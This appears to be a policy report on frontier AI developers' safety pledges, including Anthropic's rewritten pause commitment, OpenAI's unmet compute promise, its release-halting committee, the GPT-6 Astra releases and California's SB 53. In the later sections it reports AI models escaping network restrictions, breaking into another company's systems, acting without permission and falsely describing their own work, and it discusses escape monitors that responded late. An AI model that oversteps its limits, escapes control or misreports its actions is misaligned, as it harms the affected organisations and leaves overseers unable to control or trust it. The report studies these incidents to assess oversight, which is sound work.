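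It is also unclear how much the accord changes. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were taking some of the steps before the accord or had already promised them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece hostile to the large developers, goes further, saying that every signatory already had all four layers. That appears to conflict with the timetable the White House announced in December, under which the companies still had to form the internal teams and hire the auditors. Wang and colleagues had asked that pledges show what companies changed because of them, which the accord does not require.

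### Who watches the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same. The text says that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the four steps into law. One reason to try them out first is that auditing AI developers is new and a law written now might fix the wrong method in place, but the developers had already had three years of voluntary pledges in which to try things out.

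The administration has done more to follow up than its predecessor did in 2023. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic may not regard Michael as a neutral judge of its compliance. The FTC has legal powers that the accord doesn't provide. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. If a company falsely told customers that it had the controls in the accord, that might count as deceptive, although no one has yet tested the idea on this accord.

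CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and set the first dates. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. The December announcements will be the first part of the accord that outsiders can check. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is among the companies that have to make one.

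## Promises changed or unfunded: Anthropic's pause pledge and OpenAI's compute pledge

xAI missed a date that anyone could check. A safety commitment can also fail without such an obvious breach. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, and in 2026 it rewrote that promise before competition had tested it. OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power, but people who worked with the team say it received a small fraction of that.

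### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker much. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The policy required Anthropic to have strong security before training such a model, and allowed its release only if thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe.

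Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

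Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison when it measured how much danger a model added, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote in a footnote that dangerous models elsewhere did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. However, Anthropic could always amend the policy, and it had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

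Anthropic loosened several smaller requirements first. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave a reason each time, and some of the reasons were good, since rushing tests can make them worse, but the changes also made the policy easier to comply with. Anthropic kept the central promise, and in the May 2025 version it still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic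 harm without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 replaced it with

In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter standards are now among the recommendations for the industry, about which Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

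The difference is largest for AI that could dramatically speed up research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, systematically check how its models behave, and publish reports on the results. It does not guarantee that these measures will make the model safe enough.

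Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither duty applies if even one careless rival is close behind or ahead. A pause would disadvantage Anthropic most in that situation, which it considers likely enough to prepare for.

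Anthropic's duties to disclose are firmer. If it decides that AI is imposing a high risk on the world and goes ahead partly because competitors would impose that risk anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what good it does by continuing, and how it has pressed for regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These reports are substantial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August devotes about 60 pages to whether models with goals their developers did not intend could do serious harm. Anthropic also promises, without reference to competitors, to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they were.

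The softer goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap have also had some effect. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months early, in October.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. After readers questioned the wording, it clarified in April that it remained free to pause at any time. In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. This states an intention but sets no trigger that an outsider could check. Other amendments gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, but the full, unredacted risk reports now have to go to only 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received them.

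### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is what it calls a "collective action problem". It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stop while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise told *Time* magazine that stopping alone does not help if rivals carry on.

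An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause until better safeguards are ready. The market is worth 20 units. They split it evenly if they make the same choice, but a developer that continues alone gets 18 and leaves the other 2. A catastrophe would cost each of them 100 units. Its probability is 2% if both pause, 8% if only one continues and 10% if both continue. The table subtracts each developer's expected loss from its income.

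| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 10 − 2 = 8; B: 10 − 2 = 8 | A: 2 − 8 = −6; B: 18 − 8 = 10 |
| **A continues** | A: 18 − 8 = 10; B: 2 − 8 = −6 | A: 10 − 10 = 0; B: 10 − 10 = 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better by continuing. It gets 10 instead of 8 if B pauses, and 0 instead of −6 if B continues. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 0, although each would get 8 if both paused. If A promises to pause no matter what, B still prefers 10 to 8 and continues. But if A can see what B does and credibly promises to pause only when B pauses, B has to choose between 8 and 0, so it pauses. This is a good argument for conditional promises like those in version 3.0, if the developers can check on each other.

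If A paused alone, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 10% to 8%. A would be worse off, because it would give up 8 units of income to avoid 2 in expected losses. But if the rest of the world would lose 10,000 units in a catastrophe, the same reduction would save everyone else 200 in expected losses. Competition therefore explains why a company would not want to pause alone, but it doesn't show that the public is better off when the company continues.

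To show that, Anthropic needs its stronger claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. In the example, the risk would have to rise above 10% when A drops out. Nobody has measured whether this would happen, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives one reason it might. When recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in adopting it. Anthropic would presumably lose some of this influence if it stopped competing. But the evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the field, which raises the risk.

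### Did the old promise constrain anything?

Critics reply that a promise a company drops when it becomes hard to keep was never a constraint. They object equally to conditional promises. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blog Tech Trenches recalls calling an Anthropic promise to slow down only if every rival did "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival never would.

The critics are right about the most important part of the policy, the promise to pause. Such a promise is useful mainly when the company would rather not pause, and the prospect of having to do so was enough for Anthropic to rewrite it, even though the situation it feared had, by its own account, "not yet arisen". But the old policy did lead to some safety work. Anthropic credits it with forcing teams to build protections that they might otherwise have put off, and the ASL-3 protections are still in use.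 That is the company's own assessment, though a looming deadline plausibly helps security staff win arguments over resources.

The change soon had practical consequences. Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator, had already agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold.

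The 2025 version of the policy also had a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to have specified safeguards in place before further training or deployment. This would not necessarily have forced a pause, because Anthropic might already have had those safeguards, and the current policy defines its threshold differently. But Anthropic would have had to determine whether its safeguards were adequate before continuing. Under the current policy, it could declare the threshold met and, as Zinner quotes, continue "evaluating the implications".

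On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and other safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

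Anthropic gave up some of its lead without knowing whether its rivals would do the same. Six weeks is short compared with an open-ended pause, but the delay shows that a developer can slow down alone despite competition. The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders saw neither the original November date nor the training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

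Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find this out, or why it would then act on it. Amodei also wants Congress to impose a longer waiting period, of 60 to 90 days, on every frontier developer. This fits the argument from competition better than any voluntary promise, because a law that binds both developers in the example removes the reward for continuing alone.

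Anthropic's listing on the stock market in November 2026 adds another pressure. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts warned that concern for the share price could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, which should help the board resist that pressure. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces this way to override the trust in a dispute over safety.

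### How OpenAI, Google and Meta treat rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards, on certain conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The hardest condition to meet honestly is that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A second dangerous model adds little risk only if the people who would misuse it can already get the same help from the first. That may not be true if OpenAI's model is better, cheaper or much more widely used.

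The requirement to stay stricter than the rival is useful because it stops two developers that both follow it from driving each other's safeguards down. Each would have to remain more protective than the other. But one careless developer could still lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, although its required public announcement would at least give outsiders something to dispute.

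OpenAI's promise therefore stays in force until a competitor does something specific, whereas Anthropic removed its general duty to pause in advance. Other developers had also left room to consider competitors. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework made the company's adoption of some protections depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its strictest response for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so a danger that a rival's model already posed might not count.

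### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning the computing power that AI researchers need for almost every experiment. The promise was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to the *New Yorker* investigation by Farrow and Marantz, which thezvi quotes at length. Leike told them that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool".

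*Fortune* reported in May 2024, as the team was breaking up, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. In April 2026, the *New Yorker* cited four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, who said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

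The promised 20% and the reported 1% to 2% are shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount, while the four people described a share of its total compute, which was growing. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, it had promised the team 20. Its total would have had to grow to 1,000 units for 2% to equal that amount, which is unlikely because the team lasted less than a year.

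OpenAI could also have read its promise more leniently. It had given the team four years to solve the problem, so it might have argued that it had to provide 5 units a year. By that reading, 3 to 6 units in the first year would have been roughly on schedule. "Secured" might cover only chips in use, or also chips on order. The promise also didn't distinguish new chips from old ones, although old chips do much less work per hour. OpenAI published neither its total nor a schedule, so outsiders could not tell which reading it intended.

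Murati's reported answer is more damaging to OpenAI than the percentages, because she could have told Leike if the company had been on schedule under some reading of the promise. If OpenAI had promised a set number of chip-hours each quarter on a stated type of chip, both of them could have checked whether it was on schedule. Hardly anyone outside the team could see the shortfall, and team members could do little more than complain or leave. Leike resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic.

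## OpenAI's power to stop its own releases, 2023 to 2026

Leike's team couldn't make OpenAI's management provide the computing power it had promised. The board had far more formal power because it could dismiss the chief executive. It did so in November 2023 but reinstated him within five days. Since then, a board committee has gained the power to halt releases, and two state attorneys general have made that power a condition of OpenAI's new legal structure. In 2026, OpenAI delayed one frontier model and shelved another.

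### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled that company and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. Microsoft and the other investors had no vote on the board, so a majority of directors could dismiss Altman without anyone else's approval.

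On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work. They had examples, including what he had told them about the joint safety board's approvals for GPT-4, but did not give any in the announcement.

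Employees and investors therefore had only one sentence of explanation to weigh against what they knew of Altman. The dismissal also put in doubt a deal in which many employees were about to sell shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion for OpenAI. Investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

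The directors had the legal power to remove Altman. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI's next board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their broad discretion, though Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. But they had no way to keep the company going afterwards. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, owned the computers and was ready to pay the staff. The directors might have been left supervising an almost empty company while Altman built similar models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could stop him.

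The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concern about product safety. Delaying one model also disrupts staff and investors much less, because they keep their jobs, shares and chief executive. A board may therefore find it easier to halt a release than to dismiss a chief executive, even though its legal power to do so is narrower.

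### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee had four members when O'Brien interviewed Kolter for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). Another was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

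In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, obtained 20 concessions in exchange for not opposing the change.

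Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The committee stays with the Foundation and, according to Delaware News (2025), can require safety measures, up to halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend that board's meetings. By late October 2026, the Foundation had to have a second director who served only there, and the company had to start publishing annual reports on its progress towards the mission.

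The committee's power to halt releases goes further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides and the board may reverse the decision. The committee doesn't have to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Unlike the White House and Seoul pledges, the agreements are also backed by public officials. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", a remark the campaign group Not For Private Gain quoted soon afterwards.

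Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's directors had tried to do so in 2023. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality.

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee's power is real. But the public learned of it only because Musk had sued, and it does not establish which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

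### Not For Private Gain's criticism

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the agreements condition by condition in September. It was written by lawyers and policy advocates who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, but it credited OpenAI where it found evidence of compliance. It rated the company compliant on the power to halt releases because of Kolter's testimony.

The group's most practical complaint was that it found no public sign of the Foundation employing anyone to help the committee's part-time directors oversee the company. Without its own staff, the committee has to rely largely on the company to tell it what to look at. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, a co-author, had told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the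 part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

The group also objected that every Foundation director except Kolter sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. A director on both boards may have to judge the safety of plans they approved for the company.

The group is less convincing where it rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. It bases this rating on safety failures such as the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing. Such failures may show poor judgment or weak security, but an outsider would need board minutes or testimony to establish that directors put profit first. The group accepts that much of the relevant information isn't public, and it asked OpenAI to use its first annual report to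 describe the committee's resources and each time it had delayed a model.

OpenAI dealt with one of the complaints that month by appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's. He therefore appears to be the second Foundation-only director that the attorneys general required. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, until 2021, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He can question test results that a director from banking might have to accept. He still advises the government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His appointment adds expertise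 to the committee, but not the full-time staff that the group thinks it needs.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rule

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI hadn't written that standard when it published this version, but said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

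On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Eleven days later, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold.

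By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

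OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

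Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule depends on how one reads it. Read strictly, the rule required OpenAI to halt all development of a Critical model until the new standard existed, and OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet rated the model Critical in August, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it did. That defence is fair on the rule's wording, but OpenAI had not updated the framework first, and Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising the safeguards when it needed them. Within the same four weeks, OpenAI worked out what a Critical model required and judged that Astra met the requirement.

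OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, left less to judgment. Scoring a model's risk after safeguards still involved judgment, but OpenAI could deploy the model only if the score was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI instead judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It had a technical reason for the change, since it had come to think that re-running capability tests on a model with safeguards was a flawed way to measure the safeguards.

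In August OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the Critical rule. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its training, including some of Astra's, to the Hugging Face incident. It held back its largest training run until 28 August, partly because of that incident and partly because of what it was learning about Astra.

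None of OpenAI's three posts about Astra from those weeks names the person or committee that made the decisions. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation, and Altman or his designee would have decided. The posts don't mention whether Kolter's committee asked for the delay, approved it or only heard about it.

Outsiders can confirm the release date and the limits on access. A White House official also told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But OpenAI had announced no earlier release date, so outsiders can't calculate the length of the delay. They also couldn't observe the paused training.

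Outside testing gives a mixed picture of the safeguards. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one of its tests, models had a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers in simulations. Both results can be right because the tests differ, but they make it risky to rely on OpenAI's own tests to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" harm.

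### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra gave up less easily on hard tasks than earlier models, but it sometimes went ahead without permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave a false account of what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered the level of deception high.

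It is less clear which rule applied here. Neither Jain's "bar" nor the "safety standards" that OpenAI cited in November corresponds to a capability threshold. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against a dangerous model that acts on its own, and OpenAI can argue on several grounds that its safeguards are sufficient. One is that the model shows minimal signs of deception. GPT-6.1's results would have weakened that argument, but OpenAI could have relied on others, such as monitoring that stops harmful actions. The published framework probably allowed OpenAI to release the model. If so, OpenAI applied a stricter test than it had promised.

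That reflects well on the decision, but it also means outsiders can't hold the company to the same test next time. OpenAI has begun to write down more of its requirements. On the day it confirmed the shelving, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI calls these initial guidelines and expects them to change.

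Jain explained the decision to the press, but that doesn't establish that she made it. OpenAI wrote in November that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves open whether either body considered GPT-6.1.

OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 in October, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling, would have passed the same tests. The outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November may learn more, but a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages.

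The sacrifice may also have been smaller than it looks. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work would also be a poor product for the businesses that would pay most for it. OpenAI therefore had some commercial reason to stop the release, as well as a safety reason. It wouldn't have that commercial reason with a model that served customers well but could help a terrorist.

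### Do the internal rules bind?

This record can be read as evidence that OpenAI's rules now constrain it. OpenAI had written the Critical rule well before Astra existed, and it announced a slowdown within a day of getting test results. It then held back GPT-6.1, although no published threshold clearly required it to. Toner, who had lost her board seat after voting to dismiss Altman, called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

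Alternatively, the rules may bind only when management agrees and public pressure is high. Pressure was high that summer. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The Hugging Face incident became public in July. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 days after disclosing another escape by a model, and a day before its annual developer conference and the signing of the White House accord, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Staff had been more relaxed before the pressure built up. In late June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required".

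The September escape tested a rule that OpenAI had just written for such cases. Since August, staff had been expected to pause work if a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September, a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes but that OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. Unless the alarm was given a lower priority than the event deserved, staff missed the 30-minute deadline by a wide margin.

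OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This strong reaction was better than none, but it came after the rule had failed. A binding rule would have stopped the run that afternoon or night without a new system.

Employees can also put pressure on OpenAI by threatening to leave, as they did in 2023 when they forced the board to take Altman back. By August 2026 several senior safety staff had left, including Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. The leverage employees used against the board in 2023 may therefore have encouraged caution in 2026. It is an unreliable safeguard, because staff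 also stand to gain from a successful share listing, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may discourage others from objecting.

On balance, the second reading fits the evidence better. The rules made OpenAI run the tests, gave its safety staff an agreed reason to ask for a delay, and let outsiders know what to expect. But they are not known to have stopped a release that Altman was determined to make. Kolter's two formal requests come closest, because he testified about them before the summer's incidents. His remark that nobody pushed back could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily accept. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the dates of the requests, the models involved, and what management had wanted to do.

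OpenAI doesn't think internal rules are enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company complained of having paused training, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Altman and Brockman now propose common standards under which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. They would base that level partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

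## California's law that makes developers follow their own frameworks

Before 2026, an AI developer that ignored its own safety framework usually broke no law. California changed that with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect at the start of 2026. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, though they still decide what it contains. If they don't comply, the state's attorney general can seek a fine. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that pointed out xAI's missed deadline, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law with four model releases, but no fine is known to have followed.

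### What the law requires

The law's full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies that train such models share some of the duties, including incident reporting, but the law's fines don't apply to them.

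SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law applies to much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does.

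A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The words "comply with" make a previously voluntary document legally binding. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, outside assessment and the use of models inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer may rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

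A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months.

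Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. As far as is known, OpenAI's models hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so OpenAI's duty to report the break-in probably depended on whether the models had deceived the company itself. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without company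 names.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

The law's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish or silence them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports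 through it. These rules would have done little to protect Daniel Kokotajlo when he told the *New York Times* about Microsoft's test in India, because they don't cover disclosures to the press.

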